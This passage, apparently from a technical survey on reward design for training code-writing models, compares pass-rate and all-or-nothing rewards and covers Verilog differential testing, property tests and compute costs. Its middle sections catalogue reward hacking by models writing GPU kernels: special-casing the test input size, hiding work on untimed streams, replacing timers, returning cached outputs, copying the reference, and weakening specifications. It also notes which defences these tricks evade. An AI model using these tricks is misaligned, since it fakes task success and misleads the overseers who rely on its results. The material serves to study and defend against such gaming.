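Two refinements did no better than the all-or-nothing reward, which produced 40.6% correct programs. Giving harder tests more weight produced 40.4%, and using the pass rate for only the first third of training also produced 40.6%.

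The pass rate did provide the extra variation its supporters want, since 77.5% of the groups whose rewards differed at all contained at least three distinct values. To find out why this didn't help, Li and colleagues took 392 problems for which none of the 16 programs passed every test. They made one small update based on the pass rates and measured whether the model became more likely to write a known correct solution. The probability hardly changed, but it rose noticeably when they added a correct program to the group.

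A language model then compared each wrong program with the correct solution. It separated near misses, which a small fix could repair, from unsuitable programs, which used an unsuitable method, fitted the tests or ran too slowly. Both kinds appeared in 318 of the 392 problems. In 36.5% of those 318, an unsuitable program had a higher pass rate than every near miss. In 57.4% of all 392, the update reinforced at least one unsuitable program and penalized at least one near miss.

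In one problem, each entry of the output matrix must be the product of all entries of the input matrix except the one in the same position, modulo 12345. One program multiplied all the entries into one huge integer and then divided it by each entry. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program used a more promising approach but had a logical error, so it passed fewer tests and got a lower reward.

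No human seems to have checked the labels, and the models were small. But the training results don't depend on the labels, and they are consistent enough to make an all-or-nothing reward the sensible default. Random inputs probably make the pass rate even less useful than it was here, because most of them repeat the same easy case, whereas a good fixed list includes some difficult ones.

### Chip designs compared with a reference

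CodeV-R1 is the fullest example so far of differential testing as a training reward. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. A combinational circuit's outputs depend only on its current inputs. A sequential circuit also has memory, which changes with a clock signal and which a reset signal returns to its starting state. A harness that handles the clock or the reset wrongly tests nothing useful, so the check begins by analysing the reference design:

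1. A tool called Yosys extracts the names and sizes of the reference's inputs and outputs. For a sequential circuit, the analysis also finds the clock and reset signals, whether the circuit responds to the rising or falling edge of the clock, and whether a high or low signal triggers the reset.
2. The harness simulates both designs. A combinational circuit gets 100 sequences of 1,000 random inputs. A sequential circuit gets 100 sequences of 1,000 clock changes, each beginning with a proper reset, and then the same number again with random resets. If there are several reset signals, the harness tries every combination that doesn't conflict.
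3. It compares the outputs after every step. The reward is 1 if the answer has the right format and there is no difference at all, and 0 otherwise.

If a combinational circuit passes on 100,000 random inputs, the rule of three puts its failure rate at no more than about 0.003%. The circuit can still have a serious fault, because the harness generates inputs of the right size but has no information about which values matter. For example, a circuit that errs only when two 32-bit inputs are equal fails on about one random input in 4.3 billion, so this check would catch it about once in 43,000 attempts.

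Before relying on the check, Zhu and colleagues tested how often it rejected correct code and how often it caught errors. When they compared each reference with itself, which should always pass, the check rejected 0.3% of the references because of problems with the simulator and randomness. A testbench written by DeepSeek-V3 rejected 7.6%. They then had DeepSeek-V3 insert subtle errors into sequential circuits. The check caught 65% of the errors, and the model-written testbench caught 40%.

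The 0.3% is a best case, because a design always agrees with itself about details that the description leaves open, and a different correct design might not agree with it. The 65% is more worrying, although some of the inserted errors may have been harmless.

The references were modules from GitHub, and a model had written the task descriptions afterwards, so a description could easily be wrong. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write a new design from each description and kept the task only if the new design matched the original. They also removed tasks that were too easy, which left about 3,100 of roughly 150,000.

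Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked answers. The table shows what the reinforcement learning added.

| First designs correct (%) | Before reinforcement learning | After | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTLLM v1.1 | 57.4 | 72.9 | 64.8 |
| RTLLM v2 | 57.2 | 68.0 | 64.7 |
| VerilogEval v2, from a specification | 65.2 | 68.8 | 77.5 |

RTLLM v1.1 has only 29 designs, so the gain there is four or five designs, but the model improved on all three benchmarks and overtook its much larger teacher on two. This is good evidence that a comparison using random inputs can serve as a reward. It doesn't show how much the quality of the comparison mattered, because the ablations varied the training tasks and not the comparison. Training the same model with the weaker testbench would help measure this.

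### Credit for the parts that work

A Verilog module often has several outputs, and the code for one can be right while the code for another is wrong. *QiMeng-SALV* (2025) describes a training method that gives credit for each output separately. The harness compares a model-written module with the reference on random inputs and records which outputs match every time. The system then parses the module and traces each output back through the code to find the lines that produce it.

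The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Here each pair is two modules, one that gets a particular output right and one that gets it wrong. The update uses only the code behind that output in each module. The unfiltered versions in the table use all the code, including the parts that produce wrong outputs.

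| Better module in each pair | First designs correct, RTLLM v1.1 (%) | First designs correct, RTLLM v2 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully correct | 57.4 | 57.1 |
| Partly correct, unfiltered | 56.0 | 54.7 |
| Partly correct, filtered | 56.6 | 54.1 |
| Both kinds, unfiltered | 55.3 | 55.9 |
| Both kinds, filtered | 62.6 | 62.0 |

Adding partly correct modules without the filter made the model slightly worse, which fits the disappointing results with pass rates. Adding them with the filter improved it by about five points. But when all the modules were partly correct, the filter made little difference and lowered the score on RTLLM v2, so the gain seems to require some fully correct examples.

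A pass rate of 80% rewards every line of a program, including the faulty ones, whereas this method rewards only the lines responsible for correct outputs. But most ordinary functions are harder to divide up than circuits. For example, `unique` has one output, and its faulty line helps to produce all of it.

### A graded reward based on type annotations

Another way to give partial credit is to reward the stages that a program completes. Kadam (2026), in *Option-GRPO*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to use 12 Python libraries that it hardly knew, without human-written tests. The main part of the reward depends on how far the program gets:

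| Furthest stage reached | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Doesn't parse | 0 |
| Parses, but its imports fail | 0.1 |
| Stops with an error | 0.3 |
| Runs but returns nothing | 0.5 |
| Returns a value of the expected type | 0.7 |
| Passes the property-based tests | 1 |

A script derives the properties from the library's type annotations and the assertions in its source code. The properties require, for example, that the result has the right type and a consistent size, that repeated runs agree, and that empty inputs work. Two smaller terms reward concise code and agreement with the other programs in the group.

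The properties need no human work, but they are weak. In one example, a test filters a table of three rows and checks that the result has at most three rows, which would also be true if the filter did nothing. Kadam took programs that had passed the property tests and compared their outputs with reference outputs. The outputs matched for 95.4% of single-call tasks but only 76.6% of complete programs, so nearly a quarter of the complete programs that passed were probably wrong.

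The steps can also make the reward encourage a wrong program even when the check catches it. Suppose two of eight programs pass everything, one returns a wrong value of the right type and five stop with errors. Leaving aside the smaller terms, the program with the wrong value gets an advantage of +0.58, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would give it −0.58. Its advantage is positive under the graded reward because it scores higher than the five programs that crash. This helps a model that can barely use a library but becomes a drawback once most of the model's programs run.

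Training with ordinary GRPO and the graded reward raised the share of tasks solved from 28.5% to 52.7%. Kadam's full method also teaches the model reusable sequences of library calls, known as options, and uses a curriculum that moves gradually from single calls to complete programs. In the ablation, the curriculum alone added 2.7 points, the options alone added 5.4, and the full method reached 61.4%.

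Those scores come from the same kind of property tests as the reward, so Kadam also collected 132 tasks from the libraries' official tutorials and documentation and graded the solutions against reference outputs. The untrained model solved 21.4%, the one trained with ordinary GRPO 43.6%, and the full method 51.8%. Even weak properties were enough to teach the model to use unfamiliar libraries better. These comparisons don't show whether the graded steps were better than an all-or-nothing reward.

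### Rewards that don't run the program

The best evidence against relying on test outcomes comes from diffusion language models, which begin with a masked text and fill it in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two such models with several rewards. One was based on unit tests. The others checked, without running the program, whether the answer contained code, whether the code parsed, how closely it resembled a reference solution, or how well it scored with Pylint, a tool that looks for problems such as undefined names and poor style. A task counted as solved only if three separate attempts all passed.

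| Model and reward | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffuCoder, unit tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| DiffuCoder, contains code | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| DiffuCoder, Pylint score | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| Dream-Coder, unit tests | 69.1 | 61.9 | 3.6 |
| Dream-Coder, Pylint score | 70.9 | 61.8 | 4.0 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that training was often more stable with rewards that don't require running the code. The test-based reward stayed near 0 throughout a training run on difficult tasks, so the model had little to learn from. Pylint, which checks code without running it, gives almost every program a different score. Skipping the tests also cut the time needed to generate and grade each attempt by 9.4%.

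The only large improvement is DiffuCoder's on HumanEval, and Ouyang and colleagues describe the benefit as "substantial but not universal". Most of the HumanEval improvement also appears with a reward that checks only whether the answer contains code, so it can't be due mainly to what Pylint detects.

Another of their experiments suggests that the main problem was too few successful attempts. They showed DiffuCoder a random quarter of the reference solution during training, which made correct programs more common. Training with the test-based reward then produced scores of 68.1% on HumanEval and 16.3% on LiveCodeBench, both higher than Pylint's results without hints. Tests seem to work about as well as Pylint once the model sometimes writes correct programs.

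Pylint is also unlikely to score candidates A and B below a correct version of `unique`, since neither has an undefined name or unreachable code. A Pylint reward might help a weak model start writing usable programs, but it can't replace checking what they do. Easier tasks can also fix a reward that is always 0, and they keep the reward tied to correctness.

### Shared inputs and time limits

All the programs in a group should run on the same inputs, because separately drawn inputs often give identical programs different results. If all eight programs are copies of candidate B and each gets its own 100 lists of values from −1000 to 1000, some copies pass and others fail in 86% of such groups.

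The pass rate doesn't smooth out this noise. If one copy fails on a single list and the other seven pass on every list, it gets a reward of 0.99 and they get 1. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation then gives it an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0.

Changing the inputs between steps gives the harness another chance to catch B, while a fixed set that includes a 0 catches it every time. The harness can combine both approaches by running every group on all saved counterexamples and one new batch of random inputs.

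Time limits can also give identical programs different results. If a program needs 1.9 seconds and the limit is 2, some copies will pass and others will time out on a busy machine. Measuring processor time instead of elapsed time reduces this, as does repeating a run that only just exceeded the limit. A run that the sandbox itself interrupted shouldn't count, as in *Rufus-Air*.

A genuine timeout should count as a failure of the whole program when speed is part of the task. The pass rate handles this badly because a slow program still gets credit for all the small inputs, as the enormous-integer program showed. It also requires the harness to continue after a timeout. Under the 30-second limit in Kadam's sandbox, a program that hangs on all 300 inputs would occupy a processor for two and a half hours, while an all-or-nothing harness can stop after the first 30 seconds.

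### Which mistakes do more harm

If a check accepts wrong programs with probability $a$ and rejects correct ones with probability $b$, the average all-or-nothing reward is $1-b$ for a correct program and $a$ for a wrong one. The difference is $1-a-b$, so by this measure false passes and false fails are equally harmful.

That holds only for random mistakes, and a faulty check usually misjudges the same programs every time. The table uses the earlier group of two correct programs, one copy of B and five other wrong programs.

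| What the check does | Correct programs | Candidate B | Other wrong programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes no mistake | +1.73 each | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Accepts B | +1.29 each | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Rejects one correct program | +2.65 and −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Rejects both correct programs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects both and accepts B | −0.38 each | +2.65 | −0.38 |

A check that rejects every correct program usually just wastes the task, because all the rewards are 0. In the training records, such a task looks the same as one that is too hard for the model. Running a known correct program on every task that the model never solves would tell the two apart. The check becomes harmful when it accepts a wrong program, as happens if a property is based on the same misreading of the task as the model's program.

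A repeated false pass is harder to notice because it looks like success, and a model can also learn to exploit the check. False passes do the most damage on hard tasks. If none of the eight programs is correct and the check accepts one, that program gets +2.65, more than a correct program gets when two of eight pass. Zhang's results suggest that such groups are not unusual with weak tests.

On easy tasks, wrongly rejecting a correct program does more harm than accepting a wrong one. If all eight programs are correct and the check rejects one, that program gets an advantage of −2.65 when every advantage should be zero. Random rejections cancel out over time, but if the check always rejects the same valid approach, such as returning a different shortest route, the model learns to avoid it. Tasks the model seldom solves therefore need especially strong tests, while the few failures on tasks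 it usually solves need careful review.

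## Programs that pass the check without doing the task

Freshly generated inputs prevent a model from memorizing expected outputs, as it can with a fixed test list. They don't prevent all reward hacking, because other parts of the check stay the same from run to run. The inputs may share a feature, such as containing only positive numbers. The harness may let the program interfere with the comparison or the clock. If the check uses a reference implementation, the program may be able to call it. For example, a version of `unique` that found the harness's reference function in memory and returned its output would pass on every generated list.

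Most published cases involve GPU kernels, small programs that do the heavy calculations of AI models on graphics chips. The usual check runs a kernel and a reference version written in PyTorch, a library for building AI models, on the same random inputs and compares their outputs. The reward also rises with speed, so a kernel that skips work and still passes gets a higher reward than one that does all the work. Rewards for ordinary programming tasks rarely depend on speed, so the rates below may overstate how common the problem is in those tasks.

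### What one cheating kernel does to its group

KernelBench, a benchmark from 2025, contains 250 kernel tasks: 100 single operations, 100 chains of operations and 50 complete models. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 180 of them. A wrong kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored

$$0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}},$$

where $T$ is the running time. This score has no upper limit. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, used a reward that stays below 1. A correct kernel that runs $s$ times as fast as the baseline gets

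$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-0.8)}}.$$

Suppose a group of 16 kernels contains 8 that are wrong, 7 that are correct and exactly as fast as the baseline, and one that gets a 374-fold speedup by cheating. The table shows the GRPO advantages under each formula.

| | Each wrong kernel | Each correct kernel | Cheating kernel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward without a limit | 0 | 1.3 | 374.3 |
| Advantage | −0.26 | −0.25 | +3.87 |
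| Reward with a limit | 0 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Advantage | −0.94 | +0.77 | +2.17 |

Without a limit, the cheating kernel makes kernels that do the task score almost as low as failed ones. The limit fixes that, but training still reinforces the cheating kernel most. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) clips rewards at 1.5 standard deviations from the mean for a similar reason. Its method also shows the model earlier kernels with their scores, so the model can see a successful hack and imitate it.

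### Inputs that are never negative

KernelBench draws most inputs uniformly from 0 to 1. One of its tasks is ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest alone, so it doesn't change inputs in that range. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for this task that returned the input unchanged if it had the exact size used in the test, 4,096 by 393,216. The harness accepted the kernel and reported a 374-fold speedup.

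For any other size, the program ran a real ReLU kernel. Zhang and colleagues call the shortcut deliberate, and its exact match with the test size is good evidence that the model wrote it for the test. The prompt had shown the model the code that generates the inputs. More inputs from the same range would not expose the shortcut, because the program never fails on them, and neither would inputs of other sizes.

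Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the sizes and change the values. A kernel has to be correct on all four versions of each input:

| Input values | Faults they aim at |
| --- | --- |
| Unchanged | Ordinary errors |
| Multiplied by 3 | Overflow and rounding errors with larger numbers |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | Errors close to zero |
| Multiplied by −1 | Shortcuts that work only for positive numbers |

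They have a good reason not to change the sizes. Fast kernels often require sizes that are known in advance, for instance so that a loop over 64 channels can be replaced with 64 separate instructions.

Seven recent models each wrote five kernels per task. Negating the inputs exposed the most failures. The other two changes mostly revealed numerical mistakes. In one kernel, GPT-5.5 computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which loses accuracy when the two are nearly equal. The error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs and 0.236 when those inputs were multiplied by 3.

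The study also corrected the speed comparison. Recent NVIDIA chips can multiply matrices much faster in a mode called TF32, which keeps fewer digits and takes one line of PyTorch to switch on. KernelBench's reference leaves it off, so a kernel could look fast just by calling NVIDIA's standard library with the mode on. The table counts the tasks on which each correction made a difference for at least one of the seven models. For the speed baseline, a difference means that the speedup fell by half or more.

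| Tasks affected by | Single operations | Chains | Complete models | All 250 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden inputs only | 26 | 2 | 1 | 29 (11.6%) |
| Fairer speed baseline only | 16 | 32 | 5 | 53 (21.2%) |
| Both | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 (2.4%) |
| Neither | 58 | 61 | 43 | 162 (64.8%) |

The 11.6% is the share of tasks for which at least one model's kernel passed the standard test but failed a hidden one. It includes honest numerical errors, like the variance formula, so it is not a rate of cheating.

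GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models, averaged 1.43 times the reference's speed under the old rules and 0.88 times with both corrections. For chains of operations, the corrected baseline alone lowered its average from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden inputs lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85. For single operations, the hidden inputs alone lowered it from 1.37 to 1.17. Most of the apparent speedup therefore came from a slow reference, which correctness tests could not have revealed.

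### What the four distributions missed

Two language models then reviewed the 453 kernels that had passed every check and still beat the fairer baseline. Both flagged the same six. Zhang and colleagues read them and judged four to be real hacks.

The clearest of the four is a kernel from Kimi K2.6 that is meant to compute an average loss over a table of 32,768 by 32,768 predictions. Each column has a target of 1 or −1, but the kernel applies the targets to the rows. Over a billion random entries, its average is nearly identical to the correct one, even if the numbers are rescaled or negated. A single structured input in which every prediction equals its column's target would expose the mistake, because the correct answer is 0 and the kernel returns about 1. The mistake may be an ordinary bug, but a training run would still reward it.

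Another of the four looks like a valid optimization. It multiplies the numbers in each row one after another and stops once the running product shrinks to exactly 0. If the numbers are finite, every later product in the row is also 0, so the output is right, but the speedup depends on the inputs. KernelBench-Verified times kernels only on the standard inputs, and this case suggests timing them on varied inputs too.

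Zhang and colleagues also removed three tasks whose right answer is always 0. In one, a step forces every number to be at most 0, and the next step forces it to be at least 0. GPT-5.5's programs for all three simply returned zeros, with reported speedups of 34 to 235 times. These programs are correct, so no test input can make them fail, and the fault is in the tasks.

### Other ways to cheat

Generated kernels can exploit the timer. A GPU can run several instruction queues, called streams, and KernelBench's timer measured only the main one. In Li and colleagues' first training run, 82 of the 250 kernels (32.8%) moved work to extra streams. The resulting overall speedup of 18 times was entirely artificial. Instructions in the prompt were not enough to prevent this, so the researchers made the timer wait for every stream to finish.

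Their model also learned to return an object that looked like a result but did the calculation only when the harness compared it with the reference, after the timer had stopped. Outside users on GitHub discovered this exploit, which suggests that the project's own defences had missed it.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) gives the best breakdown of these exploits by type. The team, at the chip maker NVIDIA, built a benchmark of 235 kernel tasks and had language-model agents improve the PyTorch code over several rounds, without training the agents. Runtime checks and a language model that read the code rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%. That figure excludes undetected exploits and may include some legitimate kernels.

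| Exploit | Reported frequency | Countermeasure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculating with lower precision than the task requires | 6.4% (Lin and colleagues) | Tighter tolerances |
| Replacing the timing functions | 3.3% (Lin and colleagues) | Check that these functions are unchanged before and after the run |
| Moving work to an untimed stream | 2.5% (Lin and colleagues), 32.8% (Li and colleagues) | Wait for all streams, or forbid extra ones |
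| Returning a stored output | 1.6% (Lin and colleagues) | New values at a new memory address for each run |
| Delaying the calculation until the comparison | not given | Accept only ordinary arrays that already occupy memory |
| Calling or copying the reference | not given | Require a kernel that does the work |

One of the two rates for streams comes from a training run that rewarded the exploit, and the other comes from untrained agents facing a stricter harness. We would expect this gap if training amplifies whatever earns reward, but the gap doesn't prove that it does.

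Whether lower precision counts as cheating depends partly on the rules. Any tolerance wide enough for ordinary rounding error leaves some room for lower-precision arithmetic, which Lin and colleagues allow if the result meets a tight tolerance and the input and output types match. Loose tolerances can also let a kernel pass by returning stored outputs. In Li and colleagues' training, some kernels saved each output under its input's memory address and returned it when that address came up again. This should fail when the input values change, but a few old outputs were close enough to pass.

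One submission to SOL-ExecBench computed the correct output during its first run, left it in memory, and did nothing in the timed runs that followed. A harness can catch this by comparing the outputs of the timed runs, instead of checking correctness first and speed afterwards.

Copying the reference is the simplest exploit. Baronio and colleagues found models repeating the PyTorch code instead of writing a kernel, and added strict rules against it. Tehrani and colleagues list six versions but don't report how often each occurred. A program can call the PyTorch operation openly, or run it, then pass the result through a kernel that only copies it. It can also add zeros with a custom kernel, compute something and ignore the result, put its kernel in a branch that never runs, or define a kernel and never call it.

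### When the model also writes the specification

Each KernelBench task sets quantities such as the number of items to process at once. In Li and colleagues' training, some of the model's kernels reduced these quantities so that there was less to calculate, which changed part of the specification instead of meeting it. A model that writes its own properties could change much more of the specification.

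A contract is a specification with two parts, a precondition $P$ on the input and a postcondition $Q$ that the output must satisfy. A program $f$ meets it if

$$P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, f(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

A model can make a contract easier by asking less of the output or by excluding inputs. All three of these contracts for `unique` accept useless programs:

| Contract | A program that meets it |
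| --- | --- |
| For every list, the output contains no repeats | Always return `[]` |
| For lists with at most one number, the output is right | Return the input |
| For lists of negative length, the output is right | Anything |

A verifier would correctly prove that each program meets its contract, but the proof is only as good as the specification. This matters for the proof-based training that Ma and colleagues studied. If the rewarded model could also write the conditions, partial credit for each proved condition would make cheating easier, because the model could add conditions that are trivially true.

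The safest course is to finalize the specification before the model writes its program and store it where the program can't change it. If the same model has to write both, the harness can first test the contract on programs known to be right or wrong. Candidate A, which sorts its output, meets all three contracts in the table, so it would expose all three as too weak. But the model may then learn to write contracts that exclude only the faults the harness tries, which is a reason to keep some of the wrong programs out of training and use them for occasional audits.

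### Defences and what gets past them

The first defence is to run the candidate program in its own process and keep the reference, the comparison and the clock out of its reach. This stops the program from calling the harness's reference or replacing the timing functions. Lin and colleagues run each submission in a separate process, but they pass the reference outputs to the workers that evaluate the submissions. Comparing the outputs in another process would be safer. Isolation does not stop the ReLU shortcut, which needs only the program's input.

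The harness should also hide the random seeds and the distribution of inputs. A program with access to the seed can recreate the inputs in advance, so the seeds recorded for reproducing failures must stay outside the sandbox. In a small test without any training, Zhang and colleagues removed the input code from the prompts of the four tasks with confirmed hacks, and the new kernels no longer contained the hacks. During training, however, a model can discover the distribution by trial and error. For example, it can learn that the inputs include no negative numbers when a kernel that ignores them still earns a reward. Error messages that name the failed input speed up this process, so Zhang and colleagues warn against them.

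Varying the distribution catches the ReLU shortcut, but four fixed variations are easy to get around. When the original values run from 0 to 1, all the numbers in each variation have the same sign. A ReLU kernel could check one entry, return the input if that entry is positive or zeros if it is negative, and pass all four tests. Inputs that mix positive and negative numbers would catch it. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a language model read each kernel and write inputs that target its assumptions, much as ProbeGen does for ordinary programs. Varied inputs still can't catch a program that gets the right answer by calling the reference.

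To catch these programs, the harness has to check that the intended code did the work. Tehrani and colleagues start from the program's entry point, follow every name it mentions, and give no reward unless this leads to a custom kernel. The rule catches programs that call only PyTorch, and programs that define a kernel but contain no call to it. As described, it would pass the other four versions, including a kernel in a branch that never runs, because the kernel's name still appears in the code. They use GPT-5 to judge these cases, but it is also the model they are training, so the two may share blind spots.

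A stronger test is to deliberately break the custom kernel and check whether the final output changes. This would expose a program that ignores the kernel's result or calls the kernel only in a branch that never runs. It would miss a kernel that just copies PyTorch's answer, because breaking the copy changes the output. Blocking the PyTorch operation during the run would catch the copying, but many good kernels legitimately use a library for part of the work, so the task description has to specify which library calls are allowed.

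The last defence is to inspect programs with unusually high rewards. When the reward jumps, Li and colleagues have a second model read the code alongside the three most similar hacks from a growing database. They also measure large speedups again on another GPU. That removes measurement errors, but a hack will usually work as well on the second GPU.

Physical limits are a better guide to what counts as too fast. Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest possible time for each task from its amount of arithmetic and data, and review any kernel that beats it. This check would have caught the ReLU shortcut. The ReLU task's input is 6.4 gigabytes, and the H200 chip in that test moves 4.8 terabytes per second, so reading the input and writing the output takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. A kernel 374 times as fast as the PyTorch version could take that long only if the PyTorch version took about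 a second.

Large speedups can also be real. CUDA-L1 found a 64-fold speedup for a matrix multiplication by exploiting the fact that one of the two matrices was diagonal. A person or a model therefore has to read the code to tell whether a speedup is real, and model judges are unreliable. In the KernelBench-Verified review, the two judges together flagged 48 kernels but agreed on only 6, and 2 of those were legitimate.

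Choosing which programs to inspect by their reward also misses modest hacks. One of the four hacks in that review gained just 2%. When ordinary programs get an all-or-nothing reward, a program that passes without doing the task gets the same 1 as a program that does it, so the reward doesn't distinguish them. The nearest equivalent is to inspect tasks whose pass rate suddenly rises, along with a random sample of the programs that passed.

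## What the methods cost in computing and specification work

All these checks use processor time at every training step, and somebody has to write and review them before training starts. Processor time is fairly easy to estimate and reduce, but the human work is harder to estimate because hardly anyone has timed it.

### A budget for one training step

Suppose a training step covers 512 tasks, the model writes 16 programs for each, and the harness runs every program on 1,000 inputs at 5 milliseconds per run. The total is

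$$512 \times 16 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.005 \text{ s} = 40{,}960 \text{ s},$$

or about 11.4 CPU-hours. Spread evenly over 256 processor cores, that takes 160 seconds.

A reference program adds to the total, while a few simple measures reduce it. The table assumes that half the candidates are correct, that the wrong ones fail on 10% of inputs, and that the reference runs as fast as the candidates. From the third row on, each row includes the savings from the row above.

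| Arrangement | CPU-hours | Seconds on 256 cores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates only, all inputs | 11.4 | 160 |
| Run the reference again for every candidate | 22.8 | 320 |
| Run the reference once per task and store its outputs | 12.1 | 170 |
| Stop at a candidate's first failure | 6.5 | 91 |
| Use 300 inputs instead of 1,000 | 2.0 | 28 |

Early stopping saves more computing time on hard tasks, where more programs are wrong, because wrong programs run on only 10 inputs each on average. If only a tenth of the candidates were correct, the 6.5 hours would fall to about 2. Cutting the inputs to 300 raises the bound on the failure rate from about 0.3% to 1%.

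If a brute-force reference program takes 100 milliseconds per input, running it once per task uses 14.2 CPU-hours, more than all the candidates together. Storing its outputs would avoid rerunning it in later steps, but only for inputs that stay the same. The harness might therefore store outputs for its saved counterexamples and run the reference only on a small batch of new inputs.

Programs that hang can use more CPU time than everything else. If one candidate in 20 hung on every input, and the harness kept testing them after each 10-second timeout, those candidates would use about 1,140 CPU-hours. Stopping each candidate's tests at its first timeout would cut this to 1.1 CPU-hours.

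Choosing inputs well can shorten the list much further, but may save less time than the cut in tests suggests. EvalPlus has a reduced version of HumanEval+ with about 16 tests per task instead of 764, and its developers put the speed gain at just over 23%. The evaluator already stops at the first failure by default, and for such small functions, starting processes probably takes up much of the remaining time.

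### What training teams measured

Whether 5 milliseconds is realistic depends on the task. EvalPlus's figure of 2 to 10 minutes for 200 programs per task is equivalent to 0.3 to 1.7 milliseconds of process time per test. Contest problems take much longer. *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking 1,024 programs with 64 parallel workers took 552.4 seconds, or about 35 seconds of worker time per program. Checking the same number of mathematics answers took 3.9 seconds. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 427.2 seconds for 2,048 programs on 384 cores, or up to 80 core-seconds per program.

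At those rates, the 8,192 programs in the example would need between 79 and 182 CPU-hours instead of 11.4. Both teams were running ordinary test lists, so for contest problems the existing tests can take more CPU time than a thousand small generated inputs would.

The 5 milliseconds also excludes sandbox startup time. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reduces this overhead by sending each program with a batch of tests, so that it compiles only once. A standing server process launches the runner on demand. If the harness instead started a new process for every input, and each start took 50 milliseconds, the example would need 125 CPU-hours. Separate processes would, however, prevent a program from keeping a stored answer in memory between runs.

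For slow programs, a remote service can run many tests at once. The one in *RLAX* (2025) handles about 2,000 program-input pairs per request, usually in less than 30 seconds. It receives links to stored inputs instead of the inputs themselves, which reduces the data sent in one pass over a Codeforces dataset from more than 500 gigabytes to about 1.35 gigabytes. If the inputs are generated, a harness could send the generator and a seed instead.

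Checking can also overlap with other work. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) computes rewards asynchronously, which lowered the average checking time for a batch of 1,024 programs from 1,172.4 to 416.2 seconds.

The reward takes a small share of the total time when the model spends a long time on each answer. *Dockerless* (2026) timed 7,680 attempts by coding agents under three kinds of reward, one of which ran tests. The attempts took 2,308 seconds on average, and computing the rewards took 41 to 180 seconds, at most 7.2% of the total. Ouyang and colleagues' saving from skipping tests was similar, at 9.4%. Five more seconds of generated tests would barely lengthen an agent's 38-minute attempt, although tests of a large project usually take more than five seconds.

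Chip design is different because its later checks take a lot of computing. In *ChipSeek*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write Verilog designs that are correct, fast, small and low in power. Their harness compiles a design, simulates it, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, and measures its power, delay and area, stopping if the design fails any stage.

This staged filtering and running many jobs in parallel together cut the time for computing rewards by 93.5% and the time for a training step by 81.6%. If all the time saved per step came from computing rewards faster, that computation took about 87% of each step before the changes and 31% afterwards. The team doesn't separate the effects of filtering and parallelism, and still lists slow reward evaluation as a limitation.

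### Time limits for programs and solvers

A time limit that is too short rejects slow but correct programs, and one that is too long lets bad programs hold up the training step. *Code-A1* (2026) stops execution after 10 seconds to prevent bottlenecks. In their study of pass-rate rewards, Li and colleagues allowed three times the reference solution's running time, with a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30.

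Solvers also need time limits. In their proof-based training, Ma and colleagues limited the verifier to 30 seconds for programs in the language Dafny and 90 seconds for Python programs checked with the tool Nagini. A timeout counted as a failed proof, and the harness reused the result when a model submitted an identical program in the same step. Computing rewards took at most about a sixth of a one-hour training step. Lowering the limit did not shorten the step, because the verifier ran while the model was still generating.

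The example step has many more programs than theirs. If the solver spent the full 30 seconds on each of the 8,192 programs, it would need 68 CPU-hours. Sending it only the half that passed random testing would reduce this to 34 CPU-hours, or 8 minutes on 256 cores. With SpotIt's limit of 600 seconds, the same half could take up to 683 CPU-hours, so limits that long are better suited to an audit.

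### Generators and language models as sources of inputs

A conventional generator is usually much faster than a language model that writes every input. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (Ni and Li, 2025) compares Csmith with Fuzz4All, which has a language model write each test program.

| Tool | Valid C programs | Share of its programs that are valid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuzz4All | about 16,000 in 24 hours | 37.26% |
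| Csmith | about 1 million overnight | 99.96% |

Fuzz4All therefore produces one valid program every 5.4 seconds. The example training step needs 512,000 inputs, even when all 16 candidates for a task share them. Generating that many would take Fuzz4All 32 days and Csmith about 6 hours, assuming a night is 12 hours. Whole C programs are an extreme case. A model can write a list of integers much faster, but it would still have to write about half a million lists per step.

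Speed would matter less if the model's programs were much better at finding bugs. But Ni and Li report that Fuzz4All found no miscompilations in C compilers and that its programs averaged only 18 lines.

LegoFuzz uses a language model to rewrite functions from 146 open-source projects as small, self-contained ones. It tests the results and keeps the valid functions, more than half a million in all. Ordinary code then combines these into long programs without calling the model again. LegoFuzz found 66 bugs in GCC and LLVM, 30 of them miscompilations.

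Training can divide the work in the same way if the model writes one generator per task beforehand. Calling a model for every candidate takes much more computing. ProbeGen's limit of 21 calls per program would allow about 172,000 calls in the example step, so such a search is better used on a sample of accepted programs.

### What people have to write and review

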